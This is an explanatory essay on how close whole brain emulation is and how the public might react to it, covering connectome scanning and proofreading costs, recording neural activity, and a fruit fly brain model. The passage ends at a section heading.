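# Whole brain emulation: how near it is and how the public might react

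## What is whole brain emulation, and why might it shock the public?

Whole brain emulation means copying a brain into a computer model that behaves as the brain does because it reproduces the brain's internal workings. Researchers would scan a brain in very fine detail, turn the scan into software, and run it on a large enough computer. Nobody has yet completed this process for any animal, even a worm. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a roadmap for it in *Whole Brain Emulation* after a workshop in Oxford, and the field still uses their terms. The popular word is "uploading", and people who use it usually also mean that the original animal or person now lives in the machine.

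People want emulations for different reasons. Neuroscientists could experiment on an emulated brain with full control, which is impossible with a living one. Clinicians hope to try treatments for brain disorders on a model first. Sandberg and Bostrom also mention back-up copies of people, or "digital immortality". Yet Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

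### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A brain is, to a first approximation, a network of cells called neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 of them, a fruit fly about 140,000, a mouse about 70 million and a human being about 86 billion. (The counts come from Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a later online edition of the same report.)

Each neuron keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons raise or lower that voltage. When it rises past a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a pulse called a spike along its output fibre. Each spike lasts about a thousandth of a second. Spikes are all-or-nothing, so most of the information lies in which neurons fire and when.

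The spike then reaches synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to the next. At most synapses, it triggers the release of chemicals that cross a tiny gap and make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The human brain has more than 100 trillion of these connections, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* Synapses vary in strength, and their strength and number change with experience. This change, called plasticity, is how a brain learns and remembers.

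A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Biologists published the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital brains at the McGovern Institute, points out that nobody has yet used it to simulate the worm's brain activity properly. He concludes that a wiring diagram alone holds too little information. Linssen and Koene (2025) explain in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that the state of the network also depends on such things as ion concentrations and the density of receptors, which a bare connectome leaves out.

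### Emulation versus simulation

The term "emulation" comes from computer science. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, by the Carboncopies Foundation, gives the example of an emulator that lets a modern PC run programs written for the Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s. The emulator recreates the old machine's instruction set and timing so that the software runs unmodified, and it does not need to model the electrons in the chips.

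Sandberg and Bostrom carried the idea over to brains. A simulation, in their usage, mimics the outward results of a system, while an emulation mimics the internal causes that produce those results, at some suitable level of description. They also give a stricter version in mathematical form. Call the state of the brain at one moment *x(t)* and its inputs *I*. A rule *f* carries each state to the next, and a second rule *g* turns the state into output *O*:

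*x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*, *O(t) = g(x(t))*

The computer model has its own state *X* and rules *F* and *G*. It simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if, in addition, translating its states one-for-one into the brain's states turns *F* into *f*.

The extra condition is needed because *G* could otherwise produce the matching outputs by itself. The Carboncopies Foundation observes that if a virtual animal's body already has walking programmed into it, almost any signal fed into it will produce what looks like behaviour, whether the signal comes from a good brain model or a random number generator. Matching outputs would then be no evidence about the brain model.

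The strict definition is too demanding if taken literally. Brains very probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow until two runs have nothing in common (a circuit of three neurons can do this), so no copy will match the original's neural spikes for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own background noise. Whatever the copy does is then something the original might have done.

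Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a diary. If somebody trains a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, on one person's diary, it may learn to imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible one, because a diary holds far too little information to specify the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would either retrieve the memory, from the same physical trace that the writer would have used, or report that there was none. An outsider might not be able to tell the language model from the emulation on any question that the diary does cover.

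The phrase "level of description" is one of two things in this definition that matter for how people might take the news of a first success. Somebody has to choose the level, and neuroscientists do not agree on it. Jeffrey Brown, another doctoral student at the McGovern Institute, says there is no consensus on what "good enough" means. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that below some scale the details stop mattering to the brain's larger behaviour, as the motion of electrons does not matter to a Commodore 64 program. They accept that emulation is not feasible without such a scale.

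The other is that an emulation does not require its makers to understand it. They need to know the parts, the connections and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, but not why the whole thing thinks. Sandberg and Bostrom grant that some understanding is necessary in practice, if only to know which data to collect. But they think it entirely possible to know every component of a brain and still have no idea how the components produce consciousness. A laboratory could run an emulation of a mouse brain without being able to say whether it was conscious.

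### What counts as an emulation of a whole brain

A definition in terms of "the same internal causes" leaves room for argument over any actual model, so Zanichelli and colleagues propose a lower bar, which they call a minimal brain emulation. A model that falls below it is a simulation. In the online edition they list these conditions:

- The model covers approximately all of the brain's neurons.
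- An accurate connectome, detailed down to the synapses, constrains its wiring.
- It includes a diversity of cell types.
- Its units are at least point neurons, meaning simplified model neurons that have no shape, add up their inputs and fire at a threshold.
- It runs on the timescale of real spikes.

The list omits plasticity and a body, so a model could apparently satisfy all of these conditions and never learn anything. Maximilian Schons, who led the report, sets a much higher bar in his own writing. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, he reserves the phrase "biologically faithful" for models with full growth and pruning of connections, neurons built from many compartments, interacting chemical signalling systems and a virtual body. In a later essay, *Building Brains on a Computer*, he argues that any viable emulation must include plasticity, and adds that no existing model has all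 the components on his list.

So a team could one day announce a brain emulation that meets the minimal standard but is nowhere near what most people would picture. Zanichelli and colleagues write that meeting this standard makes a model a candidate, and that researchers have to measure separately how accurately it matches the living brain.

The term "whole brain" also has to be defined numerically. The first edition of the report, in September 2025, set the threshold at 90% of the neurons in the living brain, which would allow a mouse emulation to omit about seven million neurons. The stricter online edition requires 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The volume condition is sensible because a neuron count alone would let a modeller leave out a sparsely populated region, such as the brainstem, and still meet the threshold.

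### A mouse, or this mouse

A generic emulation reproduces a typical brain of a species, using data from many individuals. For example, a laboratory might build a model from the wiring of one mouse, the firing patterns of a dozen others and the chemistry of a hundred more. The result might sniff, sleep and learn as mice do, but it would not be a copy of any particular mouse. An individual emulation copies one particular animal or person, including its memories and character.

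Sandberg and Bostrom treat these as separate levels of success. In their account, a generic emulation must show the full range of behaviour typical of the species and the full capacity to learn, which is already far more than a minimal brain emulation has to do. An individual emulation must also resemble the original brain more closely than it resembles any other, and keep most of the original's memories and skills. If the original was an animal, somebody who knew it should be able to recognise it in the emulation. They place being conscious, or being the same person as the original, at a still higher level, which they leave aside.

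Moving from a generic brain model to a model of one individual's brain depends more on data than on computing power. A generic model can fill its gaps with averages, but an individual model can't, because averaging removes the differences between one mouse and another. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* makes the same point about people, arguing that what matters now is how much of one living brain anyone can observe, not how many cells a computer can simulate.

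Scientists are likely to announce a generic emulation first, and the public is likely to mistake it for a copy of a particular individual. The word "upload" makes that mistake easier, as does a video of a single animal moving. After viral posts in March 2026 about a company having uploaded a fruit fly, the Carboncopies Foundation replied that a model without an individual's memories or synaptic strengths is "a generic model, not an upload", but probably few people who watched the video read the reply.

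### The thesis

A trigger event is a single announcement that turns a specialist subject into a public controversy and prompts political action. A video that millions of people share does not qualify unless a parliament or ministry takes it up. The model case is Dolly the sheep. *Fictions, fantasies, and fears* (Nerlich, Clarke and Dingwall, 2001) recounts how the announcement of Dolly in the spring of 1997 put cloning on the public agenda, although biologists had cloned tadpoles as early as 1952.

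A Frankenstein reaction is public revulsion at scientists who seem to have made or copied life without right or care. Nerlich and colleagues found that much of the argument over cloning drew on Mary Shelley's novel, as did the later argument over genetically modified crops, which were nicknamed "Frankenstein food". This revulsion differs from ordinary worry about risk. A field trial might settle the fear that a modified crop will spread, but it won't matter to someone who thinks the scientist had no business making the crop. Nerlich and colleagues also distinguish two stories that people use, Shelley's lone scientist with one monster and the state with an assembly line of identical humans in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. A brain emulation could bring either to mind, because software is easy to duplicate.

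The thesis is that whole brain emulation could stay obscure for years, with only specialists following its progress, until one convincing demonstration, perhaps of an emulated mouse, becomes a trigger event, as the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep did in 1997. The public would then respond with a Frankenstein reaction.

The claim that few people know about whole brain emulation is plausible. In 2023, before the fly work, a doctoral researcher who studies public views of uploading wrote in The Conversation's *How uploading our minds to a computer might become possible* that there was "hardly any awareness" of the academic debate. The rest of the thesis has a technical part and a social part, and either could be wrong even if the other is right.

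The technical question is whether and when such a demonstration will happen. Muir (2026), in *How far are we from human brain simulation*, reports that scientists could recreate the brain function of a small animal within several years and that a human emulation might come within a lifetime. Schons also thinks a human emulation is likely within the next few decades. But progress might come in steps too small to make the news individually. The public may also be convinced by different evidence than neuroscientists are. A mouse emulation that met every condition above might exist only as tables of spike times and have no effect on the public, while a lifelike animated mouse could persuade millions of people even if it involved very little brain emulation.

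The social question is whether people will recoil from whole brain emulation. They might instead be indifferent or charmed. Deng says that listeners in Silicon Valley are interested when he brings it up, while in Boston he tends to get suspicious looks. Presumably, many people in both places already have some idea of what he is talking about.

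## What would have to be measured in a brain to copy it?

To emulate a brain, researchers would need to know how its neurons connect, where different molecules are, and what the neurons do while the animal is alive. They have to record the activity first, because mapping the connections destroys the brain. Mapping is still easier than recording. Dead tissue can be preserved, so a laboratory can spend years on it and divide it among many microscopes, which is impossible with a living brain because it has to stay intact.

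### Why the scan destroys the brain

A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the thinnest axons, the output fibres of neurons, are about 50 nanometres wide. Zanichelli and colleagues write that an image needs a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres to follow such fibres and show what they touch. Medical scanners are far too coarse for this. When a team at Fudan University in China used MRI to estimate the wiring of a human brain, each point in the scan covered a cube three millimetres wide. An ordinary light microscope shows much finer detail, but it can't separate details closer together than about 250 nanometres. Tissue also scatters light, so in a living mouse a microscope can pick out individual cells only in the top 1.5 millimetres or so of the brain.

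Electron microscopes have the necessary resolution, but they can image only a very thin slice or an exposed surface. So technicians kill the animal while pumping preserving chemicals through its brain. They take the brain out and stain it with a heavy metal such as osmium to make the cell membranes visible. Then they cut it into slices 30 to 100 nanometres thick and photograph each one. Or they photograph the face of the block, shave off a thin layer with a diamond knife or an ion beam, and repeat. X-rays can penetrate several millimetres and leave the block whole, but the brain still has to be dead and chemically fixed. A person's brain could therefore be scanned in these ways only after death, or if the person agreed to die.

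Software then lines up the images so that each fibre continues from one to the next. With images 20 nanometres apart, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 of them. Slices fold, warp and tear, and losing a single slice can interrupt the tracing of every fibre that ran through it.

### Electron microscopy or expansion microscopy

Expansion microscopy physically enlarges the tissue before it is imaged. Researchers soak a piece of chemically preserved brain tissue in the ingredients of a gel like the absorbent material in nappies, then add water. The gel swells in all directions and pulls the proteins apart. At sixteenfold expansion, two points that were 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to tell them apart.

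Google Research's *A new light on neural connections* describes the first use of this approach to map all the neurons and connections in a block of mouse brain. Google's partners at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria developed the gel protocol, and the combined method is called LICONN. It reached a resolution of about 20 nanometres across the image and 50 nanometres in depth, using a standard microscope that many laboratories already own.

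But the microscope took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that pace, one machine would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain. One of the fastest electron microscopes, which split their beam into 91 smaller ones, would need about 80 years. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the slow speed to the standard microscope rather than the gel, and expect faster optics to close the gap with electron microscopes.

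Electron microscopes are also getting faster. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, calculate that one microscope of a 2020 design would take 1,500 years to image a mouse brain, and one of a 2024 design about 140. The newer model costs about $500,000, so $100 million would buy 200 of them, which could finish in about eight months if they ran nonstop. Collins and colleagues rate electron microscopy as the most reliable route to a mouse brain in the near term, though they expect a working expansion microscopy pipeline fairly soon. They worry that the gels used in expansion can distort over long distances and be damaged in handling. Large brains would also have to be cut, since a human brain expanded 24-fold could be over 3.5 metres long.

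### How much data a brain yields

A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres can be divided into cubes 10 nanometres wide. Each millimetre is 100,000 cubes long, so a cubic millimetre holds 10^15 cubes and the whole brain holds 5×10^17. Storing the brightness of each cube in two bytes would take 10^18 bytes, or one exabyte (a million terabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues give the same figure.

The amount of data depends heavily on the size of the cube. Collins and colleagues assume cubes 18 nanometres wide, with one byte for each, and arrive at 85.7 petabytes, less than a tenth of the previous estimate. They estimate that the hard disks to store it would cost about $940,000, which is trivial for a project of this kind.

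By the same arithmetic, imaging would take 79 years with one 91-beam microscope, which records about 200 million cubes a second, allowing for downtime. Twenty such microscopes would take about four years.

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, 2,400 times that of a mouse brain. Scanning it would mean imaging 1.2×10^21 cubes and storing 2.4 zettabytes of data (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes). By one estimate, all the digital storage in the world in 2025 came to 16 zettabytes. The twenty microscopes would take more than 9,000 years to do the scan.

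The Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, considers electron microscopy of a whole human brain impossible because of the amount of data, and plans a coarser map of the large axons instead. Zanichelli and colleagues think the data would be manageable. Existing software can shrink such images 128-fold without harming the later tracing. With that compression, they calculate, a year-long scan of a human brain would produce about 5 terabits a second, while physicists at CERN already handle 400. Their argument seems stronger, but compression doesn't reduce the number of microscopes needed, and they imagine thousands of them in a building the size of a semiconductor plant.

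### Tracing and proofreading

To build a connectome from the images, software has to decide which patches in successive images belong to the same neuron. One of Google's methods starts from a single pixel and spreads outwards until it has filled the whole object. Such programs make split errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, which join two separate neurons. People then proofread the result by looking for these errors on a screen and correcting them.

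Correcting the tracing of neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain took an estimated 33 person-years, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. That is about half an hour per neuron. Mouse neurons are larger and branch more. Pyramidal cells, which are common in the mouse cortex, are among the hardest to trace, and correcting just the nearby axon branches of one takes about 40 hours.

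The usual estimate for mapping a whole mouse brain comes from *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. It puts the proofreading at about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. According to Schons, the report estimates that imaging would cost $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and that proofreading would cost $7–21 billion. The whole job would take up to 17 years.

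All of these numbers are projections. Nobody has imaged a mouse brain with twenty microscopes, though some later writers describe the scan as if it had already happened. Wellcome's own summary describes a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) still listed only "a portion of the mouse brain" among Google's coming projects.

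The projections are also rough. Wellcome's estimate of 100,000 person-years works out to about three hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, and its dollar figures work out to between $100 and $300 per neuron. Schons estimates that proofreading a rodent neuron costs about $1,000, or $70 billion for the whole brain. The most likely reason for the gap is that people base their estimates on different neurons, some much harder to proofread than others. The true average is hard to know because proofreaders have finished only about 2% of the neurons in the largest sample of mouse brain traced so far, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex.

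Google is working to automate more of the checking. *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, by Januszewski, Templier and colleagues, describes a system that divides the images into short fragments of neuron, proposes ways to join them, and scores each proposal by how plausible the resulting shape is. The system learned to judge plausibility from thousands of neurons that people had already checked. On high-quality images of mouse cortex, it made proofreading up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates had assumed. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that other researchers still need to confirm the gain on other data.

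If the gain holds for a whole brain, Wellcome's figure of 100,000 person-years falls to about 1,200. In later work at Google, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) cut PATHFINDER's errors by 4.4% by adding artificial neuron shapes to its training data (*AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*). They equate this with 157 person-years of work on a mouse brain, which implies a total of roughly 3,600. A large, well-funded project could manage either amount of work, although even the lower one is more than thirty times what the fly brain required.

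Other groups are also trying to reduce manual proofreading. *Probe-EM* (2026) introduces a tracing tool that needs no training of its own and cuts manual proofreading time by a third. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) still call proofreading "the rate-limiting step". They have released more than 716,000 decisions by expert proofreaders so that others can train AI systems to proofread.

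### Protein barcodes

E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, wants to make neurons easier to tell apart with a system called PRISM, which Payne (2024) explains in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*. While the animal is alive, researchers insert genes that make each neuron produce a random selection from 18 small protein tags. After killing the animal and expanding the tissue, they stain for the tags and read which ones each piece of neuron contains. Eighteen tags, each present or absent, allow 2^18 = 262,144 combinations.

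If a slice is missing and an axon stops at the gap, a fragment on the far side with the same combination of tags probably belongs to the same neuron. If two touching fragments have different combinations, the software should not merge them. Payne calls this "self-proofreading".

A mouse has about 270 neurons for every combination, but neurons that share one cause few problems if they are far apart. Getting the genes into the neurons is harder. Researchers usually deliver them with viruses, and Zanichelli and colleagues mention a recent one that reaches only 5–20% of the brain's cells when injected into the blood. Payne predicted in December 2024 that E11's approach could yield a whole mouse connectome within five years at a hundredth of the projected cost. By then E11 had tried it on part of one brain region, and the announcement was also an appeal for partners, so the five-year date is best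 read as a target.

### The cost per neuron

The first worm connectome, from 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent projects on small animals such as fruit flies and larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. Schons calculates that for a whole map to cost around a billion dollars, the price would have to fall to about $10 per neuron for a mouse and about $0.01 for a human.

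The neurons that cost $100 to proofread are small ones. If Schons is right that a rodent neuron costs $1,000, the price for mice has to fall a hundredfold to reach $10, about the reduction PATHFINDER would deliver at its best. He thinks the first mouse connectome could now cost somewhere between $100 million and a few hundred million. Multiplying by a thousand, he gets about $100 billion for the first human one, which is a hundred times the billion-dollar mark even with proofreading almost fully automated.

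### What the wiring leaves out

The grey images from an electron microscope show where two neurons meet and how large the synapse is, but they reveal very little about the molecules there. They don't properly show receptors, the proteins that detect the chemical signal, or ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane. The strength of a synapse depends partly on the type and number of receptors on the receiving neuron. How readily a neuron fires depends on its ion channels.

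Some signals bypass the wiring between neurons. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, change how whole groups of neurons respond. Biologists know of hundreds of such signalling chemicals in the brain but have working sensors for only about 12 to 15. There are also glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and gap junctions, channels that pass electric current directly between cells. The channels are only about 2 nanometres wide, so they are easy to miss.

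This is a strong argument for expansion microscopy, because researchers can wash the swollen tissue with fluorescent antibodies that stick to particular proteins. So far they can label about 20 kinds of protein in the same tissue. The LICONN team labelled the proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and a protein that reveals the gap junctions between astrocytes, a type of glia. But each extra colour requires another set of images, so thirty colours would turn the mouse's one exabyte into thirty. The team also trained software to predict where some synaptic proteins were from the shape of the tissue alone, and its predictions were accurate on samples that were not used in training. If that works for many more proteins, a laboratory could label a small part of a brain and predict where the proteins are in the rest.

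### Recording a living brain

None of this helps with recording neural activity, which has to be done before the brain is chemically preserved. Neuroscientists have two main ways to record individual neurons. They can insert electrodes, which time each spike to the millisecond but pick up only a few thousand neurons at most. Or they can genetically engineer an animal so its neurons glow when active, and film the glow. Filming covers many more neurons, but usually at 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to distinguish individual spikes in many of them. Most recordings last minutes or hours.

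No one has recorded 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, the best recordings cover about half the neurons, and the worm has to be held still. When it crawls freely, the figure drops below a third because its head moves too fast for the software to track the cells. The best recordings of larval zebrafish, which are transparent and stay still more easily, cover about 80% of the brain.

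The largest recording of a mouse brain covers about a million neurons, or 1.4% of the brain, all of them near the surface. By Schons's figures, such a recording takes 20 million measurements a second. Sampling every neuron in a mouse brain 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second, 700 times as many. Faster cameras alone won't close that gap, because light can't reach the deeper neurons and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through.

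Neural activity is harder to record in people than in animals because doctors can't genetically engineer a patient's neurons to glow. Researchers rely on electrodes instead, mostly during brain surgery. One probe can follow up to about 100 neurons at once for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a human brain to be "permanently out of reach".

Even a complete recording of neural activity would not fully show which neurons affect which. Two neurons may fire together because one drives the other or because a third drives both, and very different circuits can produce the same activity. To tell these possibilities apart, experimenters have to intervene. In optogenetics, they give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein, switch them on or off with light, and watch how the others respond. Some researchers have proposed doing this for every neuron in the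 worm, but nobody could do it for every neuron in a mouse.

### How much detail is enough

Researchers disagree about how much detail an emulation needs. Some think a map of the neurons and synapses, with cell types marked, will be enough. Others suspect they will have to record individual molecules and their shapes, or include hormones and the rest of the body. The disagreement matters in practice because scanning destroys the brain. If a protein that nobody labelled later turns out to be essential, researchers will have to scan a different brain.

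Both sides can cite evidence from small animals. In 2024 a group at Berkeley built a model of the fruit fly brain from its wiring and from which connections excite and which inhibit. When the group simulated sugar on the model's taste neurons, its activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. This suggests modellers can predict quite a lot from wiring, at least for one simple behaviour with most of the model brain silent. Sceptics reply that no one has yet built a working model of the worm from its wiring. Schons doesn't accept this as evidence against emulation. He thinks the worm is hard to record, so modellers lack the data to set the strengths and response speeds of its neurons. But this defence implies that the wiring did not supply those values, and it is still unclear whether some other measurement of dead tissue could.

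Zanichelli and colleagues propose to settle the matter by experiment, starting with worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies. Researchers would record as much activity as possible in one animal, stimulate its neurons one by one, and then kill it and map its wiring and molecules. Because all the data would come from the same animal, modellers could leave out one kind at a time and see when the model stops behaving like the animal. They could also train software to predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and proteins. For a mouse, and eventually a human, they would then scan the dead brain and use the software to fill in the activity that nobody could record.

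The first such datasets now exist in part. Researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia campus in Virginia recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Januszewski and Jain report that a preliminary version of the dataset is public. Schons estimates that a full programme on small animals would cost about $100 million.

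Nobody knows whether the rules carry over from a fish or a fly to a mammal, and Schons himself calls the approach speculative. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex offers a partial check, because researchers recorded activity there before they cut it up. There would be no recordings to compare for the rest of the mouse brain. A laboratory that announces an emulated mouse in the next decade or two will therefore probably have inferred the behaviour of all but a few per cent of the mouse's neurons.

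## How would a scan become a running brain?

Besides a connectome, a running model needs a rule for how each neuron responds to its inputs from moment to moment. Modellers first turn the connectome into a huge table, where the entry in row *i*, column *j* is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. A minus sign marks inhibitory connections. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) lists what such a table leaves out, including how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes to arrive, and each neuron's electrical properties. Modellers take these values from earlier experiments, fit them to recordings, or guess.

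### One neuron, step by step

The simplest rule in wide use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a point neuron whose voltage leaks back towards a resting level between inputs and resets to that level after each spike. Two equations describe how the voltage changes between spikes:

*dv/dt = (g − (v − E)) / T*

*dg/dt = −g / τ*

Here *v* is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, *E* is the resting voltage, and *T* sets how slowly the voltage leaks. The input still acting on the neuron is *g*, and *τ* sets how slowly that input fades. Whenever another neuron fires, *g* jumps by *w*, the weight of the connection between them. The weight is positive if the connection excites and negative if it inhibits.

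For example, a neuron might have a resting voltage of −52 millivolts, a threshold of −45, *T* = 20 milliseconds and *τ* = 5 milliseconds, with each synapse adding 0.275 millivolts to *g*. A neighbour connects to it through 100 synapses, so each of the neighbour's spikes adds 27.5 millivolts to *g*. For each simulated millisecond, the computer adds a twentieth of *g − (v − E)* to the voltage and then reduces *g* by a fifth. The first step raises the voltage by 27.5/20, or about 1.4 millivolts. The neighbour fires again five milliseconds later.

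| Time (ms) | *g* (mV) | *v* (mV) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.5 | −52.0 | First spike arrives |
| 1 | 22.0 | −50.6 | |
| 2 | 17.6 | −49.6 | |
| 3 | 14.1 | −48.8 | |
| 4 | 11.3 | −48.3 | |
| 5 | 36.5 | −47.9 | Second spike arrives |
| 6 | 29.2 | −46.3 | |
| 7 | 23.4 | −45.1 | |
| 8 | 0 | −52.0 | Voltage passes −45; neuron fires and resets |

Without the second spike, the voltage would have peaked at about −47.5 and then fallen. With these numbers, a single spike must arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire.

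A whole-brain model repeats this calculation for every neuron at every step. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the values of *v* and *g* across all neurons are the model's state *X*, and the equations and weights together are its rule *F*.

### The fly brain with one adjustable number

The numbers in the example come from the Berkeley group's model of the fruit fly brain, described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024). The group applied these equations to 127,400 neurons and gave every one the same resting voltage, threshold and time constants. They calculated each connection's weight by multiplying its synapse count by 0.275 millivolts, and by −1 if the sending neuron was inhibitory.

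That 0.275 was the only number they adjusted. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the fly's extendable mouthpart, when there is food. Simulating one second of the fly's brain activity took about five minutes on a single processor thread.

To test whether the wiring mattered, the group shuffled the weights at random. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real weights, but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled weights. The group then compared the model with living flies, using light to switch on each of 106 types of neuron in the feeding region. The model predicted that 11 of these types would activate MN9, and 10 of the 11 made real flies extend the proboscis, as did four of the other 95. The model's predictions were therefore correct for 95% of the types,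 although guessing "no effect" every time would have scored 87%.

Predictions that surprised biologists are better evidence. Biologists had thought that one class of taste neuron, Ir94e, attracted flies to low levels of salt. In the model, it suppressed feeding, though not enough to overcome a strong taste of sugar. When the group switched these neurons on in real flies, fewer flies reached for a weak sugar solution, but they still reached for a strong one, as the model had predicted.

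The model gave a similar result for grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the first group strongly activated the grooming neuron, although the wiring map suggests both would. Recordings from flies confirmed the model's result. The second group also excites three neurons that seem to inhibit the grooming neuron, which may explain the difference, but the researchers had not yet tested this explanation in flies.

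91% of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test agreed with experiment, or 84% excluding the 106 easier ones. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number. But the tests cover only two reflexes, and even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 neurons, about 0.4% of the model, so the tests provide little evidence about the rest.

Some of the failures have a clear cause. Neurons in the model fire only when stimulated, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. Inhibiting a silent neuron does nothing, so the model missed a cell type that appears to trigger feeding by inhibiting an inhibitor. The model also leaves out neuron shape, gap junctions, hunger and neuromodulators. Its behavior depended heavily on the assumption that glutamate always inhibits neurons, although in flies it can also excite them. When the group treated it as excitatory instead, bitter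 tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

The model falls a little short of a minimal brain emulation by the standard of Zanichelli and colleagues, because its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. Shiu has since joined Eon Systems, the company behind the "uploaded fly" posts of 2026.

### Neurons with several compartments

A point neuron adds up its inputs as if they all arrived in the same place. Real neurons receive most of their inputs on branching fibres called dendrites, and an input's effect depends on where it arrives. Several synapses that are active together on one branch can set off a local spike there, while the same number scattered across the neuron might have little effect.

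To capture this, modellers divide the neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage. At every step, current flows between neighbouring compartments in proportion to the difference in their voltages. Each compartment usually follows equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 after experiments on the giant axon of the squid. The equations describe how readily sodium and potassium pass through the membrane as the voltage changes, and they produce spikes without needing a fixed threshold.

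Simulating a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes roughly 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of brain time, while a single Hodgkin–Huxley compartment can take more than a thousand. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments may be enough in many situations, but that very detailed models could need hundreds. They rule out atom-by-atom simulation because it rarely covers more than a few microseconds, even for a single ion channel.

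The extra detail also adds more unknown values. Each compartment needs its own density of ion channels, which electron microscope images don't show. Modellers can adjust the densities until the model neuron fires like a real one, but several sets of densities may fit equally well.

The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort that began in 2005, built a model of rat cortex with 4.2 million detailed neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. No wiring map of that tissue existed, so software placed connections where the branches of model neurons came close together, then pruned them to match measured densities. The fly model has measured wiring but crude neurons. Nobody has yet combined measured wiring with detailed neurons for a whole brain.

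### Why frozen synapses are the deepest gap

In the fly model, the weights never change, and *v* and *g* return to rest within a fraction of a second after the activity dies down. The model therefore can't learn. It responds to sugar the same way the thousandth time as the first, apart from random variation in the input.

A human emulation whose synapses could not change might remember its childhood if the scan had captured their strengths. But it could retain anything new only while the neural activity representing it lasted, so it would probably forget the beginning of a long conversation before reaching the end.

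Modellers have equations for plasticity, and the easier ones cover changes that last up to a few seconds. For example, a synapse that has just released much of its store of chemicals transmits more weakly until the store recovers, and a short formula describes this well.

Lasting changes are harder to model. Under one popular rule, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires a few hundredths of a second before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed. This makes sense as a way to learn that one thing predicts another, but in its simple form the rule gives wrong answers when neurons fire in bursts. Rules of this type also need something to stop runaway strengthening, because a stronger synapse causes more firing, which strengthens it further. And they only adjust existing synapses, while real brains also grow new ones and remove old ones over days or weeks.

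To find the true rules, researchers would need to see the same synapses before and after learning, and record what the neurons did in between. No present method can do this across a whole brain, because microscopes that show every synapse work only on dead brains, and those that can image a living brain repeatedly reach only part of it. Comparing a trained mouse with an untrained one doesn't solve the problem, because their wiring already differed before the training. Experimenters can follow a few synapses in a dish or a slice of tissue, but conditions there are quite unlike those in a behaving animal. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that researchers still largely can't track these changes reliably.

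This gap is harder to close than the lack of molecular data. Better stains could reveal the missing molecules, but even a perfect scan shows a brain at only a single moment. One reason for optimism is that the rules of learning may be much the same in every mouse, even though each mouse has learned different things. If so, researchers would have to discover the rules only once.

A virtual mouse whose synapses never changed strength could not learn its way round a maze, but an audience might not notice. The mouse could still sniff, run and flinch in a one-minute video.

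### The computing demand

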